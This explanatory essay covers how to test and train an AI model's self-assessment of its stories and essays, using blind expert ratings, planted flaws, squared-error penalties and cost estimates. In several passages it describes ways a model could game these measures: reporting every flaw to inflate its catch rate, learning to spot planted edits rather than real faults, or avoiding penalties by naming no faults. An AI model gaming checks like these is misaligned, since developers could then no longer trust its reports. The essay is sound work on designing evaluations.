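A developer can tell overclaiming from false modesty by checking whether a model's self-scores are, on average, above or below experts' blind ratings. But a model that rated its stories 2 points too high before training and is right on average afterwards may have learned only to subtract 2. The developer should also check whether the self-scores now follow the experts' ratings more closely from story to story.

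*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their self-descriptions, lists two kinds of statement that match these checks: claims about level, such as "My accuracy on math questions is about 70%", and claims about order, such as "I am more confident on this question than that one".

A model could pass both checks and still give bad reasons for its scores. A researcher can test the reasons by planting flaws in the work. Suppose exactly 30 of 100 essays contain a conclusion that contradicts the evidence, and a model reports this flaw in all 100. It catches every flaw, but only 30% of its reports are right. The table compares this behaviour with other possibilities.

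| What the model does | Flawed essays it reports (of 30) | Sound essays it reports (of 70) | Share of reports that are right | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw in every essay | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0 |
| Never reports it | 0 | 0 | No reports | 0 |
| Reports it in 30 essays at random | 9 | 21 | 30% | 0 |
| Reads fairly well | 24 | 6 | 80% | 0.71 |

Ranking models by flaws caught alone would put the model that reports everything first. The share of correct reports is also hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how many flaws the researcher planted. If 60 of 100 essays were flawed, a model that always reported the flaw would be right 60% of the time. The last column avoids this problem, since any strategy that ignores the essay scores zero on average. The result is still rough with only 30 flawed essays, since catching 24 of them is compatible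 with a true catch rate of about 63% to 91%.

A test of self-assessment should use essays the model wrote, with the flaw edited in afterwards. Someone also has to check the other 70 essays for the same flaw, because the model may have made that mistake on its own. Flaws of taste, such as a weak ending, are harder to plant. A researcher could write several alternative endings, have readers compare each one with the original, and use one that most readers liked less.

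### Paying for both kinds of accuracy

A developer could combine these ideas in training by having the model write 2,000 stories and one qualified reader score each story blind. The model would then predict each score and receive a penalty equal to the squared error. This penalizes overclaiming and false modesty equally, and it works even with a single noisy reader per story.

To train honest reporting of faults, the developer plants faults in some of the stories and gives the model a fixed list of faults to check for. The model gives a probability that each one is present. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the correct answer, which is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it isn't. The list has to be fixed because a model that could leave faults out might avoid penalties by mentioning none.

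In the example with 100 essays, a model that confesses to the flaw every time by stating 100% has an average penalty of 0.70, the worst of the four strategies compared here. Always stating 0% gives a penalty of 0.30, and always stating 30% gives 0.21. The model that reads fairly well can reduce its penalty to 0.10 by stating 80% when it detects the flaw and 9% when it doesn't.

The reward for the writing itself should stay separate, so that a model can't earn more by writing predictable stories.

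This training needs relatively few human ratings because the stories stay fixed and only the reports change. One reading of each story is enough to grade every report the model produces about it. Damani and colleagues' training required 640,000 marked answers because their model kept writing new ones.

| | Readings | Hours at 10 minutes each | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 2,000 stories, one reader each | 2,000 | 333 | $16,700 |
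| Testing: 300 new stories, five readers each | 1,500 | 250 | $12,500 |
| Total | 3,500 | 583 | $29,200 |

The hourly rate is an assumption, and specialists may charge several times as much. For professional documents that take an hour to assess, as in *GDPval*, the same number of readings would cost $175,000. The test set would estimate the average error to within about 0.17 points if the gap between the model's score and the panel's has a standard deviation of 1.5. Each new version of the model would need its own test set, because its stories may be better or worse than the previous version's.

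It is uncertain whether 2,000 stories would be enough. Zeng and colleagues used only about 1,100 to 1,300 training examples for each of Llama's tasks. In one comparison, training on 13 times as many examples produced a smaller gain, but all of their gains were small.

A developer with this much data may not need a self-score, because the same ratings could train a separate judge. Damani and colleagues' separate model was almost as well calibrated as the one that reported its own confidence. A model may know better than another judge which steps it skipped, but to predict whether readers will like its story's ending, it has little more than the text, which any other judge can read.

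Separating the rewards could also weaken the self-score, as it did in one of Damani and colleagues' experiments, so a developer would have to check for this before paying for thousands of readings.

Planted flaws have a weakness too, since the model may learn to spot the edit instead of the fault. A sentence that someone else inserted can stand out by its wording, while a fault in the model's own draft matches the style of the text around it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that success on planted flaws carries over to real drafts only if those flaws resemble the errors found there.

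A model trained on one panel's ratings learns that panel's taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues' two groups of readers differed about AI prose. If a model learned from the readers with creative writing training, it might correctly predict that they would give its lighthouse story a 5, but a general reader who would have given the story a 7 would think the model was too modest.
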